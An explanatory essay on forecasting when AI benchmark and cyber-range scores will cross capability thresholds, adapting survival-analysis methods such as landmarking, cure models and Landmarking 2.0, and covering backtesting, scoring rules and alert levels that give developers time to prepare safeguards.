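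AI performance has changed even more sharply on cyberattack tests. The UK AI Security Institute reported results on its hardest simulated company network in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never compromised the whole network, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every completed run. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

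GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of capability. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the scores as 166 and 162.

When a test requires a long chain of successes, a small improvement at each step can produce a large improvement in the overall success rate. For example, an attack might have 20 steps, each with the same independent chance of success, and end at the first failure.

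| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A record of completed attacks would show almost nothing until a model was close to the threshold. Recording how many steps each model completed would give forecasters data to extrapolate from much earlier. Real attacks don't always follow a single sequence of steps, since a model can retry a step or find another route.

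Neither landmarking nor a joint model would have helped with the hardest network, because there were no earlier successes to learn from.

### Forecasts that were too slow, and some that were too fast

Most recent forecasters have underestimated AI progress. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The public and superforecasters, who have strong records on other questions, missed by the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but he predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94% by September.

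Over the same period, some forecasts based on accelerating curves overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in April 2025, predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by the end of August. According to the comment under tdo's post, the actual best score that month was 75%.

Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August. METR measured GPT-5, released that month, at 2 hours and 17 minutes, which is 1.8 doublings short, although its estimate would rise to about three and a half hours on the later tasks. Greenblatt found that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days so far in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically. There were no very large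 jumps, even though developers had greatly expanded their training runs.

At least one straight line has held up well. In late 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated that leading models were gaining 0.55 units a year on their capability scale, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. They extended the line to a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028, which puts it at 2.75 in October 2025 and 3.35 in November 2026. They also fitted a formula for converting capability C into a time horizon:

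horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

This gives about 39 hours for November 2026, very close to the working week that Faisal reports. Varying only the slope across its range gives 26 to 64 hours.

The match may be partly luck, since "about a working week" is a rough figure from a different set of tasks. It is also hard to reconcile with the evidence that the rate of progress at Anthropic doubled after October 2025. If leading models had improved at twice the old rate for those 13 months, the same formula would give about 350 hours. Either the leading models as a group sped up less than Anthropic's did, or the relationship between the two measures has changed.

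Growth has been much slower when models can't write out their reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured this across 43 benchmarks. Models such as GPT-5.5 could answer with 50% reliability questions that take people about three minutes, and this horizon had doubled only about once a year since 2019. At that pace, going from 3 minutes to 30 would take more than three years, compared with one year if the doubling time were 3.6 months.

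Progress on real work also appears to lag behind progress on METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives those internal figures as 16 and 9 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

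A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If internal horizons had been doubling every 3.6 months, a forecaster who used METR's curve to predict when a model would cross a threshold defined by OpenAI's own research work would have been about a year and a half too early. Slower growth would make the error larger.

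## Depending less on the curve, and testing the forecast

A forecaster who doesn't know the right growth curve can still limit the damage from choosing a wrong one. Some remedies need only the scores from the series being forecast, while others also need the outcomes of earlier series.

### Refitting, with all the scores or only the latest

The easiest remedy is to refit the curve whenever a new score arrives. If the series in the worked example stays on its true curve, it reaches 3.375 at month 15 and 4.32 at month 18, then crosses the threshold of 5 at month 20. The table shows when a straight line would reach 5, depending on when the forecaster fits the line and how many scores are used.

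| Forecast made at | All scores so far | Last three | Last two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | Month 24.2 | Month 22.4 | Month 21.7 |
| Month 15 | Month 22.9 | Month 21.1 | Month 20.7 |
| Month 18 | Month 21.8 | Month 20.3 | Month 20.2 |

The forecasts in every column get closer to the truth over time, but perhaps too late to help. Consider a developer that needs six months to install safeguards. If it refitted at month 15 using all its scores, it would plan to start around month 17 and would finish around month 23, three months after the crossing. If it used only the last two scores, it would start as soon as the month-15 result arrived and finish one month after the crossing.

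A shorter history also makes the forecast noisier. With landmarking, the analyst can choose how much of each history to use, so it is easy to try different lengths. *Landmarking with Latent Class Mixed Models for Dynamic Prediction of Time-to-event Data* points out that a joint model needs a common starting point for every series.

### Splines

A spline is a curve made of short pieces that join smoothly, so it can follow a bend in the scores without a single formula for the whole path. Rizopoulos and colleagues used splines for patients with replacement heart valves and forecast from year 7.5 to year 9.5. Their splines covered follow-up to year 19, so those forecasts stayed inside the range of the data. An AI series in calendar time has no scores after the landmark, so the forecast depends on how the forecaster chooses to extend the spline beyond the data.

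Two cubic splines can pass through all five scores of the worked series and still give different forecasts. A natural spline continues as a straight line after the last score and reaches 5 at month 21.5. Another common kind continues its last curved piece and reaches 5 at month 20, which is exactly right.

That success depends on perfect data. If the month-12 score were 0.2 points too low, the forecast for month 20 would fall by 0.2 points with a straight line fitted to all the scores, by 0.9 with the natural spline and by 3.6 with the curved spline. A smoothing spline, which need not pass through every score, would be less sensitive to such an error. But the forecaster would have to decide how much to smooth, and five scores are little basis for that choice.

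### A pace that drifts

A forecaster can let the pace of progress change at random from month to month instead of specifying how the growth curve bends. In the Wiener process described earlier, the score's monthly gains vary randomly around a fixed average. Here that average also changes, so a random rise or fall in one month affects the gains in every later month.

For the worked series, take the same uncertain line as before, with a level of 2.43 at month 12 and a pace of 0.21. If the pace changes by an independent random amount each month, with a standard deviation of τ, the variance of the score after w months is approximately

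0.15² + 0.04² × w² + τ² × w³ / 3

The first two terms come from uncertainty about the current level and pace, and the last comes from future changes in pace. Suppose τ is 0.035, so that over a year the pace typically changes by a total of about 0.12 points a month. The pace of the worked series changed by that much in its first year.

| Chance that the score is at least 5 | Month 20 | Month 24 | Month 30 |
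|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed but uncertain pace | 0.6% | 46% | 95% |
| Drifting pace | 6% | 48% | 76% |

Letting the pace drift makes an early crossing ten times as likely and a late one much more likely too. A full version of this model would also give recent scores more weight when estimating the current pace, which would make the predicted crossing earlier. But the forecasts soon become too wide to be useful, and a short series of scores is little help in choosing τ.

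### Averaging several curves

A forecaster can also keep several curves and weight them by how well they would have predicted past scores. At month 12, the worked series can be used for two tests of this kind, predicting the month-9 score from the first three scores and the month-12 score from the first four. A straight line fitted to all the earlier scores would have been too low by 0.15 points in the first test and 0.225 in the second, while a line through the latest two scores would have been too low by 0.09 in both.

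Weighting each method by the inverse of its average squared error gives the two-score line 82% of the weight. With the same uncertainty about level and pace as before, that line gives an 11% chance of a crossing by month 20, while the line through all the scores gives 0.6%. The weighted average is 9%.

Two tests are weak evidence for choosing the weights, and the curve that forecasts best over the next three months may not forecast best over the next eight. Averaging also can't correct an error that all the curves share. Both lines here put the most likely crossing after month 20, and so does their average.

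### Allowing for series that never cross

A forecaster may also think that progress could stop short of the threshold. If q is the chance that the series will ever cross, then

chance of crossing by month t = q × chance of crossing by month t if it ever will

If q, the chance that the series ever crosses, is 80%, the straight line's 46% chance of a crossing by month 24 falls to 37%. If the series still hasn't crossed by month 30, the chance that it never will rises from 20% to 83%, because under the straight-line forecast, a series that eventually crosses has a 95% chance of doing so by then.

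Statisticians call this a cure model. Cipriani and colleagues combine it with two-stage landmarking. They summarise each patient's readings with a mixed model, then fit a logistic regression for whether a patient will ever have the event and a Cox model for when. Nobody knows which of the event-free patients are cured, so the software alternates between estimating each patient's chance of being cured and refitting the two regressions. The forecast for a new patient combines both regressions.

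They tested this on simulated groups of 300 and 1,000 patients, of whom 20% or 40% were cured. Among patients who weren't cured, the mixed-model summaries generally predicted the timing of events better than the last reading did. The last reading predicted better only when the simulated risk depended on it and every patient had all ten readings, and deleting some of the readings reversed that result. The two approaches were equally good at identifying who was cured, since both used the same information from the start of the study.

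The gains were modest for 407 real kidney-transplant patients. At a landmark of two and a half years, the model ranked 68% of patient pairs correctly by risk, compared with 64% for the method using the last reading. At one year, both methods ranked 66% correctly.

A cure model needs follow-up long enough to show that events have nearly stopped, as they had among the kidney patients. An AI series that is below its threshold after two years may have stalled or may just be slow. The forecaster can't tell which from its scores, and so has to set q by judgement. Cipriani and colleagues also treat cure as fixed from the outset, but a new training technique could restart an AI series that had levelled off.

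### Landmarking 2.0

Ordinary landmarking keeps each series' summary at its landmark value for the whole window, even though everyone expects the score to change. Landmarking 2.0, developed by Putter and van Houwelingen, uses the value the score is expected to have on each later date. It works as follows:

1. Fit a working model of the marker, consisting of an average trend and a rule for how strongly readings at different times are correlated.
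2. For each unit still at risk at the landmark s, use its readings up to s to calculate its expected value, x̂(t | s), at every later date t in the window.
3. Fit a Cox model to the events in the window, with x̂(t | s) as a predictor that changes over time.
4. For a new unit, calculate x̂(t | s) in the same way, add up the hazards that the Cox model gives at each date, and convert the total into a probability.

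The last step uses the formula

π(s, w) = 1 − exp(−sum over event dates u in the window of h0(u) × exp(β x̂(u | s)))

The correlation rule has three parts. The covariance between readings at times t1 and t2 is

σ1² + σ2² × exp(−λ|t1 − t2|) + σ3² (only if t1 = t2)

Here σ1² measures lasting differences between units, σ2² measures deviations that fade over time at rate λ, and σ3² measures noise in a single reading.

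Putter and van Houwelingen tried the method on 488 patients with liver cirrhosis from a Danish trial of the 1960s. The marker was the prothrombin index, a measure of blood clotting that reflects how well the liver works. They estimated the three variances at 308, 241 and 184, and λ at 0.52 a year. If a patient's only reading, at year 3, is 30 points above the trend, the model attributes about a quarter of that to noise and puts the patient's true value 22 points above the trend. The predicted excess shrinks to 16 points by year 5, and eventually to about 13.

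They then forecast each patient's probability of dying between years 3 and 5, using models fitted to all the other patients. The table shows how much each method reduced the average squared error compared with giving every patient the same probability.

| Method | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| Joint model | 2.1% |
| Landmarking with the last reading | 5.8% |
| Two-stage landmarking | 8.0% |
| Landmarking 2.0 | 8.0% |
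| Landmarking 2.0 with a "revival" model | 8.7% |

Most of the improvement came from filtering out noise at the landmark, which two-stage landmarking already does. Predicting how the marker would change afterwards added almost nothing. The revival model, which describes the marker by counting back from the date of death, did slightly better. But the marker's steep fall began only about two months before death, too late to help much with a two-year forecast. In their slides, Putter and van Houwelingen say they are unsure how far these results apply elsewhere, since they come from one data set, one landmark and one window.

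The published version of the paper adds a simulation in which each patient's marker wandered randomly around a trend. Putter and van Houwelingen fitted the methods to 250 samples of 500 patients and compared the forecasts with the true probabilities. Landmarking 2.0 did better than two-stage landmarking, which did better than using the last reading. All three beat the joint model over short windows, but the joint model was competitive with Landmarking 2.0 over the longest window. Putter and van Houwelingen think the joint model may have done worse because it assumed that each patient's marker followed a straight line.

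For AI scores, Landmarking 2.0 still needs a trend that extends into the future. As in ordinary landmarking, the Cox model can correct some errors in that trend if past series had the same errors. When the event is the score crossing a threshold, a forecaster could keep the method's first two steps and replace the Cox model with a binary regression on the expected gap to the threshold at the end of the window. With only one series, there are no past outcomes to fit that regression to, which leaves only the first two steps, and these amount to a forecast with random wandering.

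### Grouping series by shape

An ordinary mixed model treats all series as variations on one typical path. A latent-class model allows several groups, each with its own typical path, and estimates from the scores which group each series belongs to. *Landmarking with Latent Class Mixed Models for Dynamic Prediction of Time-to-event Data* uses such a model in the first stage of landmarking to estimate each patient's probability of belonging to each group, using only measurements up to the landmark. The Cox model then uses the patient's estimated current value, averaged over the groups, and the label of the most likely group.

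The researchers simulated 1,000 or 2,000 patients in three groups with differently curved paths, and deliberately fitted straight lines to those paths. The version with group labels gave the best forecasts, because the labels carried information about how a patient had reached the current value. Without the labels, the method did no better than an ordinary mixed model, because both produced nearly the same estimates of that value.

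Results were less clear for 467 patients in an AIDS trial. In forecasts made at month 8 for the next three months, the version with labels ranked 68% of pairs correctly (95% interval 63% to 75%), compared with 66% for an ordinary mixed model and 65% for the last reading. At month 12, the ordinary mixed model generally did better than the latent-class models, possibly because fewer patients remained.

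Grouping can't reliably separate the two series described earlier that share a fitted line at month 12, the worked series and one that never reaches 5. Groups with straight paths can't tell them apart, because the two series' scores deviate from that line by equal and opposite amounts. Groups with curved paths could, but the difference between the curves is small. Even a forecaster who knew both curves exactly would match five scores to the right one only 80% of the time with noise of 0.2 points, and 63% of the time with noise of half a point.

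### Running a backtest

A backtest can show which of these remedies would have helped. The forecaster first writes down the threshold, the test version, the length of the window and the methods to compare. Then the forecaster picks several past landmark dates, rebuilds the data as they stood on each date, makes the forecasts and compares them with what happened. Every window must have ended before the forecaster runs the backtest, or it will include early crossings and leave out late ones.

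The forecaster must also undo later revisions of old scores. METR's revision of its estimate for GPT-5, for example, equalled about two and a half months of progress at the worked series' recent pace, so a backtest set in September 2025 must use the original figure. Later knowledge can also influence the choice of methods, because someone who knows that progress sped up in 2025 will be tempted to include a curve that bends upwards.

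The same rule applies to the older series used to fit the model. *Dynamic prediction of survival using multivariate functional principal component analysis* (Gomon, Putter and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of preparing those data. The "strict" way cuts every patient's record off at the landmark and drops patients who have already had the event. The "relaxed" way fits the model to complete records and cuts off only the records of the patients being forecast. In simulations with 1,600 patients, forecasts made the strict way were generally closer to the true probabilities, especially at later landmarks, even though they used less data.

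A backtest should include a very simple method for comparison. *A comparative study of methods for dynamic survival analysis* (de Swart, Loog and Krijthe, 2025) tested several ways of summarising patients' histories, including neural networks. The more elaborate summaries often struggled to beat simple ones. On Alzheimer's disease data, the best method used only each patient's last visit. For AI scores, a suitable simple method would be a straight line through the last few results.

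### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (p − y)²

A score of zero is perfect and one is the worst possible. The uncertain straight line gave the worked series a 0.6% chance of crossing by month 20. The series crossed, so the forecast scores (0.006 − 1)² = 0.988, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Without a crossing, the 0.6% forecast would have scored almost zero and the 50% forecast still 0.25. A single crossing doesn't prove the 0.6% forecast wrong, but it is 83 times as likely with a true chance of 50% as with one of 0.6%.

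The Brier score gives little extra penalty to forecasts that nearly rule out something that then happens. The drifting-pace forecast gave the same crossing a 6% chance, ten times that of the forecast that scored 0.988, but its score of 0.884 is not much better. The logarithmic score, minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them more clearly, at 2.8 for the drifting pace and 5.1 for the other forecast.

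Some series will drop out before the window ends. Rizopoulos and colleagues count such a series partly as an event and partly as a non-event, weighted by the model's own probabilities from the date it dropped out. This keeps the series in the test, but the score depends partly on the model being tested. Other researchers leave out these series and give extra weight to similar ones with complete records.

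The AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a model ranks series by their probability of crossing within a given window. It uses every pair of series at risk at the landmark in which one crossed within the window and the other didn't. The AUC is the share of these pairs in which the model gave the higher probability to the series that crossed. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Halving every probability leaves the AUC unchanged, so a model can rank the series perfectly and still be badly wrong about when they will cross. The AUC can't be computed for a single record series, because there are no pairs to compare.

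Calibration means that events happen about as often as the forecasts imply. One check is to regress the outcomes on the forecasts, both on a suitable scale. A slope of 1 is ideal, a lower slope means the forecasts are too extreme, and a higher slope means they are too close to the average. In the liver data, the slope was 0.91 for the joint model and 0.87 for Landmarking 2.0. Forecasts taken directly from the revival model had a slope of 2.72, so Putter and van Houwelingen rescaled them before comparing errors.

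To score a whole distribution of crossing dates, a forecaster can use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. It adds up the Brier scores for a crossing by every possible date:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1[t ≥ T])² dt

F(t) is the forecast chance of a crossing by t, and the bracketed term is 1 from the actual crossing time T onwards and 0 before it. The result is in months, and lower is better. For a forecast of a single date, it is the size of the error, so "month 24.2" scores 4.2. The uncertain line through all five scores gets 3.2, and the version based on the last two gets 1.1. If a forecast includes some chance of never crossing, the sum has to stop at a fixed date, or it would be infinite.

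The choice of score can reverse a ranking. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked language models to forecast quantities, such as epidemics, whose growth accelerates and may then suddenly stop. In a simulated strategy game they also used, more capable models tended to do better on the longest forecasts by the Brier score but worse by the CRPS. The more capable models had set the top of their ranges too high, expecting growth to continue, and a yes-or-no question about one threshold did not reveal the error. Someone forecasting AI scores with an accelerating curve could make the same mistake, so a backtest should cover several thresholds or the whole distribution.

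Even good scores can mislead. In the simulations by Gomon and colleagues, the AUC and Brier score did not show which methods came closest to the true probabilities. When few patients were left, some wrong models scored better than the true probabilities. A forecaster working with real data could not detect this, because the true probabilities are unknown.

### Why a dozen series can't establish calibration

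Suppose a forecaster gives each of twelve developers a 30% chance of crossing the threshold within a year. If the developers are independent and the forecast is right, there is about a 98% chance that between one and seven will cross. But if each developer's true chance is 50%, there is still an 81% chance that the number will fall in that range, so checking whether it does would usually miss an error of 20 percentage points.

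Developers are not independent, which weakens the test further. If the correlation between them is 0.5, twelve developers are equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones under the formula given earlier. The standard error of the share that crosses the threshold then rises from 13 to 34 percentage points.

Adding more developers hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number would provide only as much information as two independent ones. Estimating the share to within 10 percentage points would take about 80 independent cases, most of which would have to come from separate periods or different kinds of capability.

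A small backtest can still expose a very bad forecast, such as a 0.6% probability for an event that then happens. It can also compare predictions of the scores themselves, since the size of each error carries more information than whether a threshold was crossed.

### From a forecast to an alert

When the backtest doesn't show which curve is best, a forecaster should report the results from all the plausible ones. The table gives these results for the worked series at month 12. The fitted quadratic assumes noise of 0.2 points in each score.

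| Growth curve | Chance of reaching 5 by month 21 | By month 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Line through all five scores | 4% | 46% |
| The same line with a drifting pace | 15% | 48% |
| Line through the last two scores | 32% | 88% |
| Quadratic fitted to all five scores | 61% | 79% |

A developer that needs six months to prepare, and waits for the next test at month 15 before deciding, can't be ready until month 21. If preparing is worthwhile when the chance of a crossing before month 21 exceeds one in ten, then starting at month 12 is worthwhile under three of the four curves, and the developer doesn't have to decide which of those three is right.

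Developers can also turn the forecast into an alert level, a score below the threshold at which preparation starts automatically. A simple formula is

alert level = threshold − pace × (preparation time + time between tests)

If preparation takes six months, tests are three months apart and the score keeps rising at its recent pace of 0.255 points a month, the alert level is 2.7, or 6.5 hours. The month-12 score of 2.52 is just below that, so the alert comes at month 15 and the safeguards are a month late. Assuming a pace of 0.30, which is well within the uncertainty, lowers the alert level to 2.3, or 4.9 hours. The alert then comes at month 12, and the safeguards are ready two months before the crossing.

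Noise makes it harder to choose a level. In the next table, each test has an independent error of half a point. An alert in month 9 or earlier is earlier than necessary, and an alert after month 12 is too late.

| Alert level | Task length | Chance of an alert by month 9 | Chance of no alert by month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 6.5 hours | 3% | 62% |
| 2.3 | 4.9 hours | 14% | 28% |
| 2.0 | 4 hours | 34% | 10% |

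If a late alert is ten times as bad as an early one, 2.0 is clearly the best of these levels. If both are equally bad, 2.0 and 2.3 perform about the same.

Some alerts will be false, because the series that levels off at about 3.5 would eventually trigger all three. At month 12, its underlying score is only 0.18 points below the worked series, so an alert level that reliably gave enough warning of the real crossing would often produce a false alert for this series too.
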